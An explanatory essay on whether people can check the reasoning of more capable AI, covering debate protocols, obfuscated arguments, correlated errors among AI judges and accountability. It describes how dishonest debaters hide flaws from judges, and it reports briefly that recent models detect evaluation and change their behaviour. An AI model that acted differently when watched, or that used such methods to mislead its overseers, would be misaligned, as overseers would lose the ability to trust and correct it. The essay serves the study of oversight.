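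### Why people differ in what they learn

If all people are universal explainers, anyone should be able to learn quantum computing. Patel raised this with Deutsch, who founded the field. Patel cited a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults fell into the lowest level of literacy, meaning they could not reliably find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether these people could really explain quantum computing.

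Deutsch said that they could learn to. He accepts that brain damage can put some things out of a person's reach, but does not believe that a fifth of the population has damaged brains. In his view, the rest lack software, by which he means ideas, habits and interests that people can acquire. He compared them to his friend Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin and has a brain capable of learning it, but will never want it enough to do the work. When members of Deutsch's family had to emigrate, they learned languages they had never wanted to speak. Someone whose culture gives little place to logic would likewise have to learn much more than a few technical terms to understand quantum computing.

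About a billion people have learned Mandarin, including people who are bad at school, so we know that ordinary brains can learn it. We have no similar evidence that nearly everyone could learn quantum computing, which makes the comparison with Mandarin weaker than it looks.

Patel also brought up identical twins adopted by different families. He said that their IQ scores correlate at about 0.8, roughly as closely as one person's scores on different days, and that this suggests something in the brain matters more than upbringing. Deutsch replied that identical twins might share an unidentified trait that leads adults to treat them alike at a critical age. Patel objected that researchers have not found any such trait, even though parents would all have to respond to it, if only unconsciously.

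Patel seems to have the stronger argument in this exchange, but the twins are not strong evidence against Deutsch's main claim. They show, at most, that genes affect test scores in ordinary conditions. Two people could differ greatly in how fast they learn and still be able to learn the same things eventually. To test whether they can, researchers would have to give people with low scores many years of excellent teaching and a strong reason to learn. If some of them still failed, Deutsch could say that the teaching had been wrong or that they had not wanted to learn enough. This makes his view hard to refute, which is a reason to be wary of relying on it.

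Nagel's comparison with people who have a permanent mental age of nine raises a different difficulty for Deutsch. He would presumably say that their hardware is defective. But then he accepts that someone can speak, reason and ask questions and still be unable to understand relativity. He needs a reason to think that the rest of us have no such limits at all, not just that we can understand relativity.

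### Theories that nobody can picture

Vlerick and Boudry think that McGinn has confused two ways of failing to understand. People might be unable to represent some part of the world, meaning that they could never produce a true theory of it. Or they might have a true theory and never manage to grasp it intuitively. Vlerick and Boudry call the first failure representational closure and the second psychological closure. The two can come apart:

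| Can people produce the true theory? | Does any theory make intuitive sense to them? | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, the true one | The Earth goes round the Sun |
| Yes | No | A quantum particle in two places at once |
| No | Yes, a false one | Existing theories of consciousness, if McGinn is right |
| No | No | The true theory of consciousness, if McGinn is right |

Quantum superposition, the idea that a particle can be in two places at once, baffles almost everyone, but physicists still use its equations to predict very accurately how particles behave. Similarly, a mathematician can calculate with infinity without being able to imagine endless space. Vlerick and Boudry say that McGinn mostly describes how bewildering consciousness is, and then concludes that people cannot produce a true theory of it. Consciousness is bewildering, but bewilderment did not stop physicists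 from developing an accurate theory of particles.

McGinn argues that people can only explain things by combining parts. Treating this as a claim only about which theories feel right is slightly unfair to him. It is also about which theories we can construct, so if it were true, it would limit science as well as intuition. But it may well be false. In quantum mechanics, two particles can be linked so that a complete description of the pair doesn't follow from separate descriptions of each particle. People found that theory even though it doesn't fit McGinn's pattern very well.

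Intuition can also improve. Vlerick and Boudry quote the philosopher Robert McCauley, who notes that the ideas that the Earth moves and that solid objects are mostly empty space once seemed as absurd to people as quantum mechanics does now. Vlerick and Boudry conclude only that McGinn's argument fails, not that human minds can understand everything.

Someone can also understand a theory well enough to judge a machine's reasoning without grasping the theory intuitively. Physicists who can't picture superposition can explain why an experiment gives the result it does, and Deutsch and others used superposition to invent a new kind of computer. So even if a machine's argument never becomes intuitive to the people who study it, they may still learn to work with it and find mistakes in it.

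People who lack a concept can often judge reasoning that involves it. Nicholas Saunderson lost his sight as a baby and later lectured at Cambridge on Newton's theory of light and colours. He presumably never knew what red looks like, but he could follow the geometry of a prism and could have caught a student's mistake about it.

### Missing knowledge and missing capacity

In his reply to Chollet, published by MIRI, Yudkowsky moves his air conditioner example from the eleventh century to 1517 and says that people then did not know how the temperature of a gas is related to its pressure. An air conditioner squeezes a gas, which heats it, and pipes it outdoors, where it loses heat. The gas then expands and becomes colder than the room, so it can absorb heat from the air inside.

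A teacher could supply the missing fact in an afternoon. Her pupil could push air into a bladder with a hand pump and feel the pump get warm, then let the air rush out and feel that it was cool. The rest of the explanation needs only ideas that people had in 1517, such as that hot things lose heat to cooler ones. A pupil who followed all this could probably suggest using the same machine to keep meat fresh, which would be good evidence that she understood it.

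Yudkowsky says that the gap between a human and a chimpanzee is similar to the gap between people today and a person from 1517, but much larger. The two gaps also differ in kind. An afternoon of lessons could give the person from 1517 the missing knowledge, but the chimpanzee lacks the capacity to learn it. Neither would see the point of the drawing, so that failure alone does not show whether knowledge or capacity is missing.

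The obvious way to test whether a machine's argument is beyond human understanding is to have the machine teach it to people. If even one person learns to understand it, it is within human capacity. Failure is weaker evidence, because the machine may be a poor teacher or its lessons may have left out a necessary fact. Missing capacity would become the likelier explanation only after a great many failures, perhaps by thousands of able students who had years of lessons from a machine that had taught other hard subjects well.

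### What each side can claim

None of the arguments for limits gives much reason to doubt that people can check answers. A driver who could never understand relativity can still check that her satellite navigation has brought her to the right street, even though the system would soon go wrong if its designers had not allowed for relativity. But this kind of checking requires a way to test the result, and some plans cannot be tested safely.

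Deutsch's argument is strongest for checking steps. If a machine writes out its reasoning so that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, a person with enough time and paper could check it all without any special insight, however clever the machine is. In practice, the person may have to trust a computer to do the checking, since an engineer who has to approve a plan this month can't spend 317 years checking it. The argument does not cover reasoning that the machine does not write out in this form.

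Neither side has settled whether people could understand all of a machine's reasoning. Deutsch has not shown that the human mind can produce or understand every explanation. McGinn, Nagel and Rees have made it reasonable to suspect that some explanations are beyond us, but they have not given reason to think that these begin just above the level of the best human thinkers. Rees expects that even beings as different from us as we are from insects will face mysteries they cannot solve. A machine only slightly smarter than us might therefore be unable to understand many of the things that we can't.

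## Why checking can be easier than finding, and where that fails

The number 8,051 is the product of two primes. Someone who doesn't know them can try dividing it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, and will succeed on the twenty-third attempt, with 83. Someone who is told that the answer is 83 × 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. The difference grows with larger numbers. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of the product of two 1,000-digit primes. A computer can check a proposed pair of factors in a split second, but finding them is practically impossible, and the security of the internet depends on that difficulty.

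Factoring, like sudoku, is a counterexample to the argument's fourth premise, that a mind cannot assess reasoning it could not have produced. These examples don't show how much a weak judge can check in general, or with what help. Computer scientists have studied versions of that question for about half a century, and some of their results show that a weak judge can check a surprising amount.

### Problems with answers that are easy to check

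Computer scientists consider a method fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Multiplication as taught in school is fast in this sense, because doubling the number of digits roughly quadruples the work. Trying every combination of a lock is slow, since the work grows tenfold with each extra digit.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. An example is whether a driver can tour 30 towns and return to the start in under 2,000 kilometres. If so, a list of the towns in the right order is a certificate, because anyone can add up the distances. Finding that list by trying every order would require comparing more than 4 × 10³⁰ routes. Much better methods exist,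 but nobody knows one that is fast for every map.

Every problem in P is also in NP, since a computer that can solve a problem quickly can check an answer by solving the problem again. Most computer scientists believe that NP also contains problems outside P, so that finding an answer is sometimes harder than checking one, but nobody has proved it. OpenAI's claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture, would not settle the matter. A proof is needed because a problem that looks hard may have a shortcut. For example, anyone who notices that 8,051 equals 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², can factor it as (90 − 7) × (90 + 7) without trying a single prime. No one has found a shortcut that works for all large numbers or ruled one out.

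NP is also less reassuring than it sounds, because by definition it includes only problems whose answers are easy to check. Outside NP, finding can be easier than checking. Anybody can write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. A customer who needs a program that stops can protect herself by accepting only programs that come with a proof she can check, but she will reject some programs that would have stopped.

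Certificates have another limitation, which matters more for judging plans. A problem that has certificates for its "yes" answers may not have them for its "no" answers. If no route is shorter than 2,000 kilometres, nobody knows of short evidence that would always show it. Likewise, an engineer can show that a bridge design is unsafe by pointing to one bad joint, but to show that it is safe she must account for every joint.

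### Testing a stronger prover with random questions

A person can sometimes check a claim by questioning whoever makes it, even when no certificate would let him check it. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. He puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them to her again and asks whether he swapped them. She will be right every time if the colours differ, but can only guess if they don't. The chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million, so after twenty correct answers he can be almost certain that the colours differ, even though he can't see the difference.

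This is an interactive proof, in which a limited checker questions a more powerful prover who may be lying. The same method works on a mathematical problem. Suppose the checker wants to know whether two railway maps without station names show the same network drawn in two ways. If they do, a list matching their stations is a certificate. If they don't, no one has found a short certificate that works in every case. But the checker can secretly pick one of the maps, redraw it with the stations moved around, and ask the prover which map it came from. If the networks differ, a powerful enough prover can always answer correctly, but if they are the same, the prover can only guess.

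In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on the work of several others, proved that conversations of this kind can establish the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP and probably much more, including the question of who wins a turn-limited game of Go if both sides play perfectly.

The checker needs only modest computing power, while the prover may need an enormous amount. The checker may also learn very little about why the answer is right. The colour-blind man still doesn't know what red looks like, and someone who has tested the railway maps may not be able to point to a difference between them.

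### How debate is meant to work

Shamir's questions depend on the mathematical structure of the problem, and a question like "should we build this power station?" has no such structure. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using an opponent instead. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Two AI systems see the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
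4. A human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. One system's win is the other's loss.

In the paper's example, Alice and Bob argue about where someone should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought of the passport problem or the express service, but can assess each point once someone raises it. The debate ends when one side does not expect another statement to change the judge's mind.

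Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They illustrate it by counting primes. There are 168 primes below 1,000. Suppose Alice says there are 169 and has to say how many are in each half of the range. The true figures are 95 and 73, so at least one of hers is wrong. If she says 95 and 74, Bob disputes her count for the upper half, and she has to divide her 74 between its two quarters. After about ten rounds she is making a false claim about a single number, perhaps that 913 is prime. The judge only has to do some addition and check that number. A dispute about the primes below a billion would take about thirty rounds.

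The range of problems a debate can settle depends on its length. A polynomial-time judge with no help can decide problems in P. If one system offers evidence for the judge to check, the judge can decide problems in NP. A reply from an opponent extends the range further, and so does each extra round. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE.

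This theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which may require unlimited computing power, and that the judge decides the last small question correctly. Irving and colleagues stress that the complexity theory results are "analogies only" and that experiments are needed to find out whether people can judge real debates.

If the assumptions held, the fourth premise would fail badly, because a judge could reach the right verdict on arguments far too large for it to produce or even read. The judge would see only one path through each argument, and that path is good evidence about the rest only because a capable opponent chose where to attack. Similarly, a novice can count the score of a finished game of Go and infer that the winner probably played better moves, even though the novice couldn't have found those moves or explained why they were good.

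### When nobody can find the flaw

Bob could beat Alice because he knew which half of her count was wrong. Real debaters may not know which part of an argument is wrong. *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano's 2020 report on debates between people, describes dishonest debaters who made long arguments containing a mistake that neither side could locate. It calls these obfuscated arguments.

A computer can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. For example, if 8,051 were prime, dividing 2⁸⁰⁵⁰ by 8,051 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 2,274, so 8,051 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 83 and 97. Computers can do similar tests on numbers hundreds of digits long.

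Suppose a dishonest debater says that such a number has no prime factors except itself. He picks a smaller number X and makes two claims, that there is no factor below X and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows from the test that one claim is false. But if she could always say which, she could narrow down the range until she found the factor, and no one knows how to do that in a reasonable time. She can say only that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about her proof that the test works.

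A judge might see through this example, because proving that a test works is much easier than searching for factors. Barnes and Christiano were more worried by debates about physics, including questions about icebergs and a ball on a string, in which dishonest arguments looked much like honest ones. To build a dishonest argument, they explain, the debater starts from the answer he has to defend and picks a related claim that is probably true if his answer is right, and about as likely as not if it is wrong. He argues that the claim is true and supports his answer, then defends that claim by the same method. After enough repetitions, he either is defending something true or has collected enough plausible falsehoods to support nearly anything.

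Checking a sample of the steps helps little. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them wrong, and a judge checks 100 at random. She has a one in ten chance of finding the mistake. If she first put the chance of such a mistake at 50 per cent and her check finds nothing, she should lower it only to about 47 per cent. She would have to check 900 steps to have a nine in ten chance of finding the mistake.

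Sampling works better when an argument can survive a few mistakes. If it would take ten wrong steps to make the conclusion false, a judge who checked 100 steps would find at least one of the wrong ones about 65 per cent of the time. If it would take 100 wrong steps, she would almost certainly find one.

Obfuscated arguments greatly weaken debate's theoretical guarantees. Barnes and Christiano say that if the debaters can use only fast methods, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that can use randomness. MA falls far short of PSPACE and is close to what a judge could do with one system and no opponent.

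The same problem can arise when a machine knows more than its judges. An experienced doctor may be rightly confident of a diagnosis that she could not justify to a layperson in an afternoon, because she relies on concepts and instincts that took her years to acquire. She could write out a justification in terms the layperson understands, but it would be very long, and her instincts might not help her find a mistake in it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* similarly points out that a computation can be short in a form that an AI can judge but too long for the AI to write out in a form that people can judge.

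### Prover-estimator debate

One way to avoid the problem is to stop requiring the honest side to find the mistake. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the two systems different jobs. The prover, Alice, breaks her answer into smaller claims. The estimator, Bob, estimates how likely each claim is to be true. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She breaks that claim down, and they continue until they reach something a human can judge. If Alice was right about the direction of Bob's error, she gains in proportion to its size, and Bob loses the same amount.

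Suppose Alice has written a 1,000-step argument with one wrong step, and neither she nor Bob knows which step it is. She divides the argument into ten parts. Bob knows that one part is bad, so he gives each a 90 per cent chance of being sound. Alice picks a part and divides it into ten pieces, and Bob gives each piece 99 per cent. She then divides one of those pieces into its ten steps, and he gives each step 99.9 per cent. The human checks the step Alice picks, which is almost certainly sound. Bob's estimate was then only 0.1 percentage points too low, so Alice gains almost nothing. In the original form of debate, she would probably have won.

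Bob can defend himself in this way even when he cannot solve any of the smaller problems. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, with not too much more computing power than Alice has, he can find probabilities that she cannot, on average, tell from the truth. The computing power he needs rises exponentially with the number of parts in each division, so Alice may divide a claim into only a few parts at a time.

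An honest Alice must be able to correctly answer every smaller claim that comes up, and her argument must be stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each of its claims has at most a small chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to reverse that conclusion, so ρ is 4. If each study had a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the conclusion would have at most a 4 per cent chance of being wrong. For a chain of ten claims that must all be true, ρ is 10.

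The difference grows with each level of the argument. If Alice's claims go down d levels, the proof guarantees her an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) for an honest, stable argument. With three levels, that is 1/256 if ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 if ρ is 10. Bob's estimates must be accurate enough that a dishonest Alice earns clearly less than this, and the computing power he needs grows with the square of the accuracy. With the same number of parts and levels, he would therefore need about 1,500 times as much computing power if ρ were 10 instead of 4.

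Long mathematical proofs are the worst case, because one wrong step can ruin them. If Alice has only a fragile argument for a true conclusion, the judge will probably reject it, much as the cautious customer rejects a good program she can't check. This failure is safe, but we could lose a great deal if the best argument for a new drug or a power station were fragile. The theorem also doesn't show whether ordinary training would produce debaters who play this well.

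An earlier version of the theorem was wrong because it defined stability badly. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake, and they helped write the corrected version of July 2026.

### Products, papers and policies

Outside mathematics, nobody can prove that checking is easier than finding, and people who work on AI disagree about how often that is true. Christiano thinks checking is much easier in nearly every field of research. An average computer scientist can recognise an important new idea that she would never have had. A physicist who could not have discovered general relativity can see that it explains the observations. Engineers can tell whether a computer chip is good by running programs on it. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, adds that a website like Instagram takes engineers years to build, but anyone can quickly see whether it works.

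John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting machines to pursue the aims people intend), thinks this is badly wrong. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he looks round his house at things like his keyboard, refrigerator and carpet. He expects that if he researched almost any of them thoroughly, he would find a flaw that he had never noticed and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that customers don't notice.

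His best-known example is a portable air conditioner with a single hose. It blows hot air out of the window, so warm air from outdoors has to leak in to replace it. Customers gave one such model 4.7 stars out of 5. Other people have defended the customers, who mostly want to cool one room, which the air conditioner does.

The two men are partly arguing about different things. A buyer who misses the fault in an air conditioner could hardly have designed a better one, so the example doesn't show that finding is easier than checking. It does suggest that checking can be too hard for most people to do well even when it is easier than finding. Someone deciding whether to trust a machine's plan needs to know whether she can check it, and it helps her little that writing the plan would have been harder.

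They have also argued about what happens when someone is trying to hide a fault. Wentworth says that reviewing a scientific paper seems easier than writing one only because reviewers are allowed to miss things. If they faced execution for overlooking a mistake, few would think themselves competent to review. Christiano replies that on those terms nobody would be competent to write papers either, and that a reasonable chance of catching a fault is often enough. He adds that a fault is usually easy to confirm once found. Someone who claims a program has a security hole can prove it by breaking in. A company could therefore have one machine write its software and another attack it.

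That is a good reply for software, but it has the same limitation as certificates in NP. A successful attack proves there was a security hole, but even a hundred failed attacks don't prove there are none. Wei's website could work perfectly for its users and still be leaking their passwords.

The reply is weaker still where nobody can demonstrate the fault. Suppose a machine recommends a new way of funding pensions, and a second machine predicts that it will fail in thirty years. A government can't check this by trying the policy, the way a company can check an attack by running it. Even in thirty years the answer may not be clear. A comment on Wentworth's post gives the example of a product that works only if each of 100 workers does their part correctly. When it fails, none of them can tell from the failure whether they did their own part correctly.

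Sometimes it is hard to know what to check for. The same comment describes someone choosing a refrigerator, who wants the one that is best by her own long-term values. If a machine gave her a mathematical proof that it had found the right one, she might check every step and still not know whether the proof made the right assumptions about her values. A more intelligent checker might not help much if she doesn't know what she wants.

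Christiano seems to have the better case where people can run tests, or where an honest critic can point to a fault that others can see for themselves. Wentworth's case is stronger for judgements about what people want, and for policies whose results come late or only once. But Wentworth puts the chance that Christiano is basically right at about zero, which seems too confident given how much people already achieve by relying on work they couldn't do themselves.

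### What a judge cannot tell apart

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives an exact description of one limit on any judge, human or machine. Mahran's model partitions all the cases a judge might meet into groups, where the judge cannot tell apart cases in the same group. The judge's conclusions depend only on what it perceives, so they must be the same for every case in a group.

Suppose a family doctor is marking a machine's readings of chest X-rays. Two of the X-rays look the same to her, but one shows an early tumour and the other is clear. If she relies only on what she sees, she has to accept the same answers for both, so there is at least one possible answer that she would mark wrongly. Nothing will warn her, because her marks look the same whether or not her eyes are good enough to judge the X-ray.

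The result is almost obvious when stated like that, but it is a better guide than the fourth premise to where a judge will fail. The judge has to notice the differences that matter, such as the one between a sudoku row with two 7s and a row with one, but doesn't have to be as clever as whoever produced the answer. In the theory, two judges can also each see differences that the other misses. Mahran shows that adding a judge makes a group more discerning only if the new one can tell apart at least one pair of cases that the others can't, so ten doctors with the same training might be no better than one.

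The theory covers judges who look at each case separately and remember nothing between cases. The colour-blind man escapes the limit because he remembers whether he swapped the balls. Mahran notes that debate, in which two systems argue before the judge, is an attempt to get past this limit, and that his main result does not cover it.

The doctor could try the colour-blind man's method by shuffling the two X-rays, showing them to the machine one at a time, and asking which was which. If it was right twenty times in a row, she would know that the pictures differ. But the machine might be telling them apart by a scratch on one of them. A second machine, set up to prove the first one wrong, could at least show her the scratch. She would still need a biopsy to be sure about the tumour.

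## Judging reasoning one cannot follow

People rely every day on doctors, engineers and mathematicians whose reasoning they can't follow, and few would call this foolish. Even a family doctor may trust a specialist who sees a problem on an X-ray that looks normal to her, much as her own patients trust her. If people have good reasons to rely on human experts, they might have similar reasons to rely on a machine.

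### Good reasons at second hand

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that someone has good reasons to believe a claim if she has good reasons to believe that somebody else has good reasons to believe it. Hardwig believed that relativity is correct, though he could not read the books that support it and suspected, from his experience with first-year calculus, that no amount of effort would help. He had reason to think that physicists had done the work needed to establish it.

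Experts depend on one another too. Hardwig describes a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists collected the data. Five groups then searched more than two million photographs and found 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known where a particular number in the paper came from.

Hardwig concluded that a layperson who accepts someone as an expert should defer to him. She may raise objections, but only he or another expert can judge whether they are sound. The main exception is when she has grounds to think that he is lying, biased or protecting his colleagues. In *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Almassi rejects Hardwig's view that the layperson has no evidence for the expert's claim itself, but agrees that experts depend on each other.

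Hardwig noted that a chain of people relying on each other must end with someone who has the evidence. A patient may trust her doctor, who trusts a cardiologist, who has studied the trials. If no human could follow a machine's reasoning, every chain that relied on that reasoning would end with the machine. Deferring to the machine could still be rational, but no human could find its mistakes by going through its reasoning.

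### Arguments

When experts disagree, a novice has to decide which of them to believe. Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence she might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, signs of bias, and past record.

An expert's arguments give a novice limited help, because she usually can't tell whether the premises are true or how strongly they support the conclusion. But she may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman counts this as an inconclusive sign that the first knows more. He is warier of quick and polished answers, because a well-coached witness can also give them.

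Polished writing is an even less reliable sign of sound reasoning in a machine than in a person, because language models write fluently whether they are right or wrong. Many also display a chain of thought, the text that a model writes while working towards an answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that seeing this text leads people to believe the system knows more than they do, and to defer to it. Unanswered objections are still informative if a capable rival raises them, and debate between AI systems is based on this idea.

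### When the other experts are copies

Agreement among experts adds little evidence if they all repeat the same source. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Suppose an expert endorses 80 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones, and a novice starts out thinking a claim is equally likely to be true or false. If the expert endorses the claim, the novice should raise her estimate to 80 per cent, and if a second, equally reliable and independent expert also endorses it, to 94 per cent. But if the second expert is a follower of the first, her estimate should stay at 80 per cent, however many followers there are.

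Agreement among a thousand copies of one model, like agreement among a guru's followers, can't rule out a mistake they all make. It can rule out a random slip, since a model may answer the same question differently on different attempts.

Models from different companies are not fully independent either. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on a multiple-choice test with four options per question. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so human experts would probably also match more often than chance. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI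 Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy.

Kim and colleagues also had models grade other models' answers by comparing them with their own. Each judge overrated weaker models because it marked the mistakes they shared as correct. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were mistaken.

If a panel has n judges and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, it provides about as much evidence as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applied this formula to ten AI judges, made from five models with two sets of instructions each, that picked the better of two responses. The correlation was 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. For three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok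 4.5, it was 0.56, which made them equivalent to 1.4. These three were right about 92 per cent of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 93 per cent of the time.

Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. Suppose the key were wrong on 4 per cent of questions, and each judge independently made real mistakes on another 4 per cent. The judges would appear to be right about 92 per cent of the time, as these three did, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random mistakes to the key barely changed the figure for the ten weaker judges, but those judges were wrong so often that a few errors in the key would make little difference.

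Other experiments have also found shared errors among AI judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent votes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reported that mixing families does not by itself make errors independent when every judge gets the same prompt. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models even shared errors with a different kind of AI judge.

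Adding weaker judges to a panel may help because they make different mistakes from the stronger ones. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel became equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9, and its majority vote became slightly more accurate. People might be useful on a panel of machines for the same reason, even if each person were less accurate than any of the machines.

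### Credentials and interests

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because examiners pass trainees who have mastered the methods and facts the examiners accept. Examiners can therefore use an exam to check a machine's answers against what they know, but not to confirm answers that go beyond their knowledge.

An examination is also weaker evidence about a machine than about a person. An examination for doctors tests only a small part of their work. It is useful largely because people who pass it have usually learned the rest in years of training. A machine that passes may not have. A licensed doctor will be much the same next year, while a company may replace its model within months. Goldman thinks it is reasonable to trust people trained by a proven expert, but a new model can lose an ability the old one had without anyone intending it.

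A novice can often find out about an expert's interests without knowing the field. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 5 per cent of the reports funded by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38 per cent of those funded by non-profit organisations. People can likewise ask who built a machine and who profits from its advice. But training may give a machine aims that its makers did not intend, and a declaration of funding would not reveal them. If its copies had the same aims, their support would be as suspect as the original advice.

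### What a clean record is worth

Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the best evidence a novice can get. The novice can't check the expert's answers when he gives them, but she may be able to later. In 2000, hardly anyone could tell whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see. Similarly, a driver who knows nothing about engines can tell whether a mechanic's repair worked.

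Judging by track record works as well for machines as for people, because it doesn't require anyone to follow the reasoning. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can count as an authority. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) contrasts the view that an authority needs beliefs and the ability to give reasons with the view that it only has to be better placed to supply reliable knowledge. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that a machine could be both an expert and a scientific instrument. What people call the machine hardly matters for judging its record, since they test a thermometer in much the same way, by comparing its readings with temperatures they already know.

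If a machine has a probability p of being wrong each time it answers, the chance that it gets n answers in a row right is (1 − p)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the chance of 300 right answers in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent, and at higher error rates it is smaller. So if people check 300 answers independently and find no errors, they can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent. More generally, a clean record of n answers puts the error rate below about 3/n at the same confidence, which is roughly 10 per cent for 30 answers and 0.1 per cent for 3,000. A single error in 300 answers would raise the limit from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

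The calculation assumes that each answer is an independent test. If the 300 questions came in 30 groups of ten, and the machine always got a whole group right or a whole group wrong, the record would provide only as much evidence as 30 independent answers. The calculation also assumes that the unchecked cases resemble the checked ones, which is often false where mistakes would matter most.

Suppose a machine runs a power grid, and one in every 1,000 of its decisions concerns a certain kind of emergency. A random sample of 300 decisions has a 74 per cent chance of including none of these. The machine could therefore fail in every such emergency, and the sample would probably still show no errors. Its overall error rate would be below 1 per cent, but its failures could still cause blackouts.

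A machine's track record is less helpful in new situations, because it contains nothing like them. A machine that has chosen the right treatment for 300 patients with familiar infections has no record with a new virus. An irreversible decision may allow only one attempt, so there may be no record of similar decisions. If a mistake could kill millions, people would also want an error rate far below 1 per cent. To be confident that the rate was below one in a million, they would need to check about three million answers and find no errors.

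A machine might also behave differently when people are checking it. Tony Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. Checkers can partly guard against this by selecting answers at random from the machine's ordinary work after it has finished, but only if they can check any answer they select.

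Some philosophers doubt that Goldman's criteria free a novice from relying on trust. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that the criteria will not reliably lead her to a better justified judgement. *Knowledge about skepticism* (2026) adds that people are right to use them, but that they extend our trust in experts rather than replace it. This seems correct, since someone who looks up a machine's record has to trust whoever marked the answers. But this requires much less trust than accepting the machine's reasoning would, provided the markers could tell right answers from wrong ones.

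### Holding a more capable system to account

Societies also have to oversee their experts and remove the bad ones. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed what he calls cognitive comparability, a rough likeness between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. He thinks accountability depends on it.

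In his account, which draws on the political scientist Mark Bovens, an accountable institution discloses what it does, justifies its decisions to another body, and faces penalties if it performs badly. A central bank may disclose little of its reasoning, but legislators can still question its governor, check whether inflation is on target, and appoint a replacement. One kind of check can make up for weakness in another because legislators and their staff can assess the bank's performance themselves.

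Rost calls a gap of this sort bounded. It becomes radical when the overseers can no longer independently evaluate the more capable party well enough for the checks to work. All the checks then weaken together. Overseers who can't understand what is disclosed to them gain nothing from disclosure, can't test the justifications, and don't know when a penalty is due.

Rost says that there is no sharp threshold between bounded and radical gaps. Part of his conclusion also follows almost automatically from his definition, because a gap counts as radical only if oversight has already begun to fail. To a related charge of circularity, he replies that existing institutions get mixed results on his tests, so not everything fails them. That is fair, but it leaves open how far ahead a machine would have to be before the gap became radical.

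As Rost explains it, the philosopher Joseph Raz thought an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do. A patient has reason to protect her health, so she may do well to follow her doctor's orders. She needs to know the doctor's record but not the pharmacology. Raz restricted this to cases where people can still judge the authority's performance themselves. Rost thinks they may manage this if the gap between people and the machine is moderate. If the gap is radical, the machine may change the world so much that nobody can tell what would have happened without it, and it may be able to influence the measures people use to judge it.

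The strongest reply to Rost is that institutions already hold experts to account despite very large gaps in knowledge. Few legislators could run a central bank, and few patients could assess a heart valve. In a companion paper, Rost rates accountability as strong at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI by early 2025. The FDA reviews evidence before a device goes on sale, collects reports of harm and can withdraw approval. This rating is one analyst's judgement, and most of the devices are narrow systems that the FDA's reviewers can still assess.

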